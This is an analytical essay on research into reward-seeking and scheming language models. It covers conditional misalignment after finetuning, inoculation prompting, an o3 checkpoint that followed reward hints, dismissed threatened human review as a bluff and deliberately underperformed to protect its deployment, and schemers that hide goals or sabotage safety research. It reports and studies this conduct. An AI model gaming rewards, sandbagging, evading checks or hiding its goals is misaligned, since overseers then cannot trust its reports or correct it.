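Developers often discover hacking only after a model has learned it, and then try to remove it with further training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025, as described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The models in MacDiarmid's study had learned to hack during reinforcement learning and had also become *misaligned* more broadly, behaving badly in ways that training had never rewarded. The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat.

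After safety training, the misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. We would expect this from habits tied to context, since the training changed the model's responses only to the kind of prompt it covered. But a reward-seeker could show the same pattern if it had learned that graders reward good manners in chat and successful results in agentic tasks.

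Dubiński and colleagues produced similar splits without any reward. They finetuned models on examples, including code with hidden security flaws, since training on such code is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. They either mixed this code with ordinary helpful conversations or trained on the conversations afterwards, then asked the models open-ended questions such as how to make money quickly. In half of the tests, they cued the model by telling it to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code.

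| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, the rest ordinary conversation | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, the rest ordinary conversation | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

Mixing in good examples therefore mostly hid the problem. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, and with the cue present it gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time at the 20% mixture and 43.3% at the 90% mixture. Adding good examples afterwards worked much better, leaving 0.41% misaligned answers, though an unmodified model gave none.

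The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions safely. But when the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

These models received no scores during finetuning, so they could not have learned from it that bad behavior scores well. Behaving well in one context and badly in another is therefore weak evidence of reward-seeking, since ordinary learning from examples also produces this pattern. The pattern is better evidence that correcting a behavior in one context can leave it intact in another.

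Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide more directly relevant evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Schoen's team found their alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Reward-seeking predicts this, because a model that behaves well to satisfy a grader learns what the grader rewards and has no reason to behave the same way elsewhere. A habit could also explain the result if signs of a grader came to help trigger good behavior. Højmark and colleagues call the support preliminary.

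### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed reward in place and changes only the training instructions. The prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) range from asking the model to hack whenever it can, because this helps the developers find weaknesses, to warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such hacks.

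MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting, which tells the model during reinforcement learning that a reward hack is allowed, reduced broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. The hack earned the same reward with or without the prompt. If training had taught the model only a rule such as "edit failing tests", permission to edit them should have made little difference to its behavior elsewhere.

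One explanation is that permission in the prompt changes which motives training strengthens. Without permission, a model that edits the tests has to disregard what its developers want, and the reward strengthens that disregard. With permission, a model can edit the tests while following instructions. This explanation fits both Turner's account and the behavioral selection model. A model that already wanted only reward would edit the tests with or without permission, so the prompt must mainly affect what kind of model training produces.

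Another explanation is that the prompt becomes a cue for the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by finetuning GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the distinctive format used for the 90 questions, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Nine of the ten models trained this way almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it.

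Instructions with a different meaning also worked as triggers. Some of the models claimed to be Hitler after an instruction to be funny when role-playing, or after one *never* to adopt unexpected characters. This is strong evidence that these models were responding to surface features of the prompt, since a model that acted on the meaning of its instructions would have done the opposite in the second case. But some copies never responded to a given trigger, while others responded 90% of the time.

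Conditions closer to reinforcement learning reduced the effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When another model wrote the training answers, GPT-4.1 went on to give misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if the training prompt was present. When GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers itself, as it would in reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment.

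Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning explains why a wrong answer is appropriate, and so works like a longer inoculation prompt. They didn't test reinforcement learning, where models usually learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. The cue explanation may therefore matter less for MacDiarmid and colleagues' result than for these experiments.

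### New flaws after old ones close

When developers fix one flaw, a reward-seeker should look for another. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to read a simulated regulation, such as a rule about insider trading, and write a plan that scores well under it. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, a program writes a patch that closes it and adds the patch to the model's instructions. Plans that break a patch earn nothing, and plans that beat the previous best score earn extra.

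The model kept finding new loopholes as the patches accumulated. In 32 settings based on real regulations, the researchers had removed historical patches to see whether the model would find the loopholes those patches had closed. It found 61% of them, while a version that read the same growing list of patches but didn't learn from its rewards found 43%. Larger penalties slowed the search but didn't stop it.

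A habit tied to one loophole would have failed after the first patch, so this behavior is more flexible than test editing. But it is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than it looks, because the instructions included the scoring rules and the task was to write a high-scoring plan. The model never had to choose between doing the task and seeking reward. Training also rewarded new strategies directly, which could teach a general habit of looking for gaps in rules.

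The researchers also asked the model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it couldn't reliably tell. A reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense should have at least some idea of which plan would score higher. The model seems to have learned to search for weaknesses in regulations without learning much about the program that scored its plans.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) corrected a reward during training without telling the model being trained. They trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing with a reward model that had learned people's preferences. At intervals, a separate language model looked in the answers for undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favor, and wrote penalties for them. A judge then applied the penalties to every answer.

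The penalties suppressed the patterns and let training continue for longer before quality declined. That result fits both explanations, because training would reduce a penalized behavior in either kind of model. Without the penalties, the patterns spread to most answers and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. A habit can easily spread to places where it isn't rewarded, but a model that adopted a style only to raise its score would have no obvious reason to use it in its reasoning.

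Neither experiment tested the case that would best distinguish the explanations. Researchers would have to stop rewarding one hack partway through training, tell one copy of the model about the change but not the other, and then give both copies a kind of task they hadn't trained on, with a new flaw in it. A reward-seeker told of the change should abandon the old hack immediately and exploit the new flaw. A model run by heuristics should keep using the old hack until training removed it, and should miss the new flaw.

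### When the model thinks nobody is grading

Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker has nothing to aim for if there is no grader, so its behavior becomes hard to predict. A terminal reward-seeker might then fall back on habits from pretraining, which could be helpful. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments appeared well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader. That result fits this possibility, but it also fits a habit of cheating only in tasks that look graded.

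A convincing test is difficult to set up because researchers have to record the model's behavior to study it, and a capable model may suspect that it is being recorded. Some models also reason about graders that aren't there. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to correct many such errors. A model that gets better at recognizing when its score counts will also get better at noticing when it doesn't, and an instrumental reward-seeker could then stop performing for the grader and act on its further goal.

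## Whether reward is pursued as an end or as a means

An instrumental reward-seeker behaves like a terminal one as long as its score still matters. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed that the grader rewards finished tasks. It may have wanted only the high score, or it may have wanted to protect some other goal and expected that failing the task would lead to retraining. Either motive would lead it to make the promise and then break it. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish the two, so a large grader gap is compatible with both. OpenAI likewise warns that metagaming "may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental".

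One of OpenAI's results looks like evidence that o3 treated its score as a means. In the question-answering task where a high score would stop the model's deployment, o3 underperformed on purpose in 1.7% of samples after capabilities training and in 10.8% by the time of its release. OpenAI thinks the released model was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences for its deployment or abilities. A model that cared only about its score on the questions would have had no reason to lower it. But a model that pursues reward as an end might also underperform if it took the warning about deployment as a clue that the real grader rewards low scores.

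### A reward-seeking habit with a goal behind it

In *How training-gamers might function (and win)* (2025), published on Redwood Research's blog, Vivek Hebbar disputes the expectation that a model with a further goal would sometimes mention it in its written reasoning. Hebbar writes that schemers, meaning instrumental reward-seekers, "think about reward just as often as terminal reward seekers". The sentence came up in the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a write-up of a small experiment with o3 checkpoints, and one of the researchers described there how this could happen.

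Suppose a model comes to want power beyond the current episode and realizes that high scores will help it keep that goal. Pursuing reward directly then works in nearly every training environment, so training reinforces this behavior, and the model no longer needs to recall why it wanted high scores. Its reasoning would be full of references to graders and scores, and its desire for power would become apparent only when pursuing reward stopped serving that desire.

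Mallen and Shlegeris object that a step of reasoning that training never uses may fade. The formula for test editing gives a rough idea of how fast. Let $p$ be the probability that the model thinks about its further goal during an episode. If doing so never changes its actions, the reward is the same either way and training doesn't push $p$ in either direction on average. Now suppose the extra thinking lowers the reward by 0.01 because developers penalize long answers. With a learning rate of 1, $p$ takes about 90,000 steps to fall from 1% to 0.1%, so this direct pressure is very weak once the thought is rare. The formula leaves out other updates to the same parameters, which could erase an unused goal much sooner.

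The researcher who described this possibility doubts that it applies to o3, because the model wasn't capable enough at long tasks to pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently. The argument is mainly a reason not to take a more capable model's reasoning as evidence that it has no such goals just because the reasoning doesn't mention them.

### Offering the model its reward

Developers can also change what the model stands to gain. In an *honest test*, they truthfully offer a model full control of its parameters and training process inside a sealed environment, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model may well understand that accepting could stop its release. In a trap, developers deceive the model, for example with a fake chance to escape, and a capable model may recognize the deception. The predictions below draw partly on Mallen's essay for Redwood Research.

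| Kind of model | If it believes the offer | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward on the current episode | Takes control and sets its reward to the maximum | Does what it expects the real grader to reward, probably its ordinary task |
| Wants to be the model people use | Declines, so that developers keep it | Declines |
| Seeks reward to serve a long-term goal | Usually declines, so that its goal stays hidden | Declines |
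| Wants what its developers intend | Does its ordinary task | Does its ordinary task |

Developers learn something about a model's motives if it takes the offer, but a model that declines could be any of the four. They could offer a schemer something else, such as computing power to use as it likes. But they don't know what a schemer wants, and it may expect to get much more of what it wants later by staying undetected.

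A reward-seeker has good reason to doubt an offer of reward for taking control because, as Mallen points out, developers might interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did. Suppose its ordinary task would earn a reward of 0.8, while taking control would earn 1 if the offer is real and 0 if developers step in. It should take control only if it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be real. At 70%, a pure reward-seeker does its task and looks like a well-behaved model.

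Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to believe them, but Mallen doubts that either will reliably work. If they instead train the model not to take such offers, it may learn that the offers are fake.

Even if a model believes the offer, its choice may not show whether it pursues reward as an end. Throughout training, high reward and surviving selection went together. An honest test may be the first time they conflict, and Mallen thinks a model that had always pursued reward might then choose to avoid being noticed and removed. A model could also take the offer for a reason other than wanting the reward, for instance because it thinks its developers want to see it seize control.

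### Odd or even

In the experiment in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model has to output a number. It is instructed to give an odd or an even number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that the opposite parity earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues' example, in which o3 answered 4 when asked for an odd number, comes from a version of the same task. The researchers wanted a task this simple because they couldn't tell what o3 was responding to in more realistic scenarios, where it would often recognize a safety evaluation, reason about it at length, and misbehave anyway. When the model only has to output a number, the question of whether the scenario is real doesn't arise.

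A late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training consistently followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference to how often the models followed it.

In a set of evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The checkpoints must therefore have aimed actions at the grader without reasoning explicitly about it in at least 7% of transcripts, so counting only what a model writes about graders underestimates how often it tries to please them.

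When researchers renamed the reward field in the toy experiment, the model's behavior depended on the new name. It didn't follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", but over training it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade". The simplest explanation for the toy result, that the model notices an odd piece of metadata and assumes it is there to be used, can't account for this difference. A habit of raising any number with a favorable name could explain it.

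In another variant, the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language with eight symbols. The hint uses more than 400 of these symbols to print `reward = value % 2`, which gives a reward of 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The program computes the code for each character in turn. It adds 11 ten times and then adds 4 to get 114, the code for "r", then subtracts 13 to get 101, the code for "e". By the end of capabilities training, the model could decode the hint entirely in its reasoning, and then followed it.

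Unlike in Højmark and colleagues' style experiments, the model had to work hard just to find out what the grader would reward. A rule such as "when you recall what is being graded, do that" does not easily explain this. But models trained on puzzles may decode any strange text they see. An encoded hint about a "cost" would help distinguish pursuit of reward from a habit of decoding, since a model with only the habit would still decode the hint but should have no reason to act on it.

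The researchers also checked whether the model was confused about what they wanted. They told it that following the hint would be misaligned, then gave it increasingly specific and emphatic instructions not to follow it. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint.

The threat of being caught didn't stop it either. One version of the prompt gave a percentage of responses that "must be checked" for compliance with the user's instructions. The model responded somewhat to this number, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. Another version said that a person would review the model's reasoning whenever it violated the instructions, but the late checkpoint didn't entirely stop following the hint. In its reasoning, it often decided that the threat was a bluff. In one example, it wrote, "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review."

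### Would a schemer give itself away?

One commenter thought that only a model that comes close to seeking reward on the episode would cheat this openly. They reasoned that a schemer, or a model that wanted to stay in use, would see that developers can easily train this behavior away and wouldn't risk exposing itself for one number.

The researcher who had described the reward-seeking habit disagreed. Colleagues had often called o3 "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found the results less worrying for that reason, but the researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is". The model seldom seemed to weigh the risk of being caught against the reward and choose the reward. Instead, it talked itself into thinking that nobody would catch it, that developers intended the behavior, or that they wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. Some of its reasoning could not be interpreted.

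The researcher also questioned whether exposure would do a schemer much harm. The checkpoints hadn't yet been trained to appear well behaved, and OpenAI went on to train and release o3, so a schemer could correctly have expected to be deployed whatever it did with the hint. Suppose that a schemer values passing the task at 1, because failing carries some risk of modification, and values keeping its long-term goal at 1,000. It should follow the hint if the chance that doing so leads to retraining that changes its goal is below one in a thousand. The commenter must think the chance is higher, while the researcher doubted that misbehavior on this scale had ever led to such retraining.

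How much the experiment can show depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose we start out thinking a model is equally likely to be a terminal reward-seeker or a schemer, and that terminal reward-seekers follow the hint 60% of the time. If schemers follow it 5% of the time, seeing the model follow it once raises the probability that it is a terminal reward-seeker to about 92%. If schemers follow it 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for schemers, and measuring it would require a model organism whose scheming resembles the kind that training might produce.

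It is also unclear why the rate is lower in the released o3. The commenter guessed that OpenAI had reduced the behavior mostly "for the right reasons", since it probably hadn't trained the model on tasks like this one. The researcher replied that when the released o3 ignores the hint, its reasoning often shows that it suspects an alignment test, but the researchers hadn't yet checked whether this suspicion causes the better behavior in this task. OpenAI also reports that models' reasoning about reward increased again when they received further capabilities training after safety training. It hasn't studied this in depth, but the result suggests that the tendency can be easy to revive after safety training.

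The commenter conceded that o3 was not the most encouraging example of safety training, but still thought that following the hint would be a serious mistake for a coherent schemer. But the model Hebbar's account suggests needn't be coherent. It could have a long-term goal and still follow the hint out of a reward-seeking habit that it rarely examines.

### Reward now or reward later

Even a model that wants reward for its own sake might want reward beyond the current episode, including the reward of every copy of itself, now and in the future. This *beyond-episode* reward-seeker has a schemer's reasons to hide its goal, because it would lose future reward if it were retrained or withdrawn. It would refuse the offer in an honest test if accepting would lead to either outcome. How far ahead a model's goal reaches therefore matters more for safety than whether it wants reward as an end or as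 a means.

Pretraining may lead a model to seek reward for all its copies rather than only in its own episode. People write about an AI model as one thing with one name, and developers often train it to have a consistent character across conversations, so when the model starts to care about "my reward", it may mean the reward of all its copies. Training may do little to correct this, because the two goals usually lead to the same actions when episodes don't affect each other.

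If episodes do interact, pursuing reward beyond the current episode can reduce reward within it. Suppose developers ask a model, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on its last task, and reward an honest answer with 1 and a lie with 0. An on-episode reward-seeker admits to cheating, but a beyond-episode one might lie so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, giving up 1 for a chance to exploit the flaw in many later episodes. Training uses only that episode's reward of 0, so it weakens the motive to lie. More training in which several copies of a model work together would create similar conflicts, such as whether a copy should help another with its part of a project even if its own part suffers.

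This pressure could make the model care only about the current episode, which would be a small change because its goal would still be reward. Or the model could learn to act as if it cared only about the current episode, in order to keep its broader goal. The second outcome requires more planning, and each failed attempt exposes the broader goal to correction, so the first seems more likely for models that plan poorly. But developers' tests favor the second, since a model that cares about later episodes has a reason to pass them.

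The goal might also change after training. Mallen expects that if a model has a few long-term aims alongside its short-term ones, the long-term aims are somewhat likely to prevail as it reflects on its goals. A model with a goal like "maximize current reward" has little reason to preserve that goal for the future.

### What depends on the answer

An on-episode reward-seeker is likely to reveal itself at some point. It may try to seize the reward signal without taking much care to hide the attempt. Mallen reasons that the current episode is its only chance and that it may not care what happens after it has rewarded itself. It is also likely to take tests honestly, since it has no reason to hide an ability when using that ability earns the reward. A schemer, however, could deliberately fail a test of its hacking skills so that developers underestimate it.

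Noticing the problem might not solve it, because training against the warning signs can produce a model that hides them. Mallen describes developers having to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training against those signs anyway, and falling behind competitors.

The answer also affects what a model does when graders lose their leverage over it. An instrumental reward-seeker would then be free to act on its further goal. Mallen distinguishes two kinds of terminal reward-seeker. A *conditioning* one always acts as if it is in training, however unlikely it thinks that is. A non-conditioning one gives reward less weight the less likely it thinks training is. Suppose a non-conditioning reward-seeker's desire for reward is ten times as strong as its other motives combined, but it thinks there is only a 5% chance that it is in training. Reward then has a weight of 0.5 and the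 other motives a weight of 1, so the other motives decide what it does.

Training gives some advantage to models that always assume they are in training, because other models may slack off when they wrongly think they aren't. This advantage could be small if models in training are rarely confident that they are in real use. Models in real use also seem to think about graders sometimes. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed that it knew it was in real use.

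If reward does stop controlling a model's behavior, the outcome depends on motives that training under a grader may barely have tested. Mallen thinks a model with some good values might do better safety research than a pure reward-seeker. A model with a slight desire for long-term power might instead sabotage that research where it sees little risk of getting caught. Even a model that still cares mainly about reward might do this, because the sabotage need not reduce its reward on the current episode.
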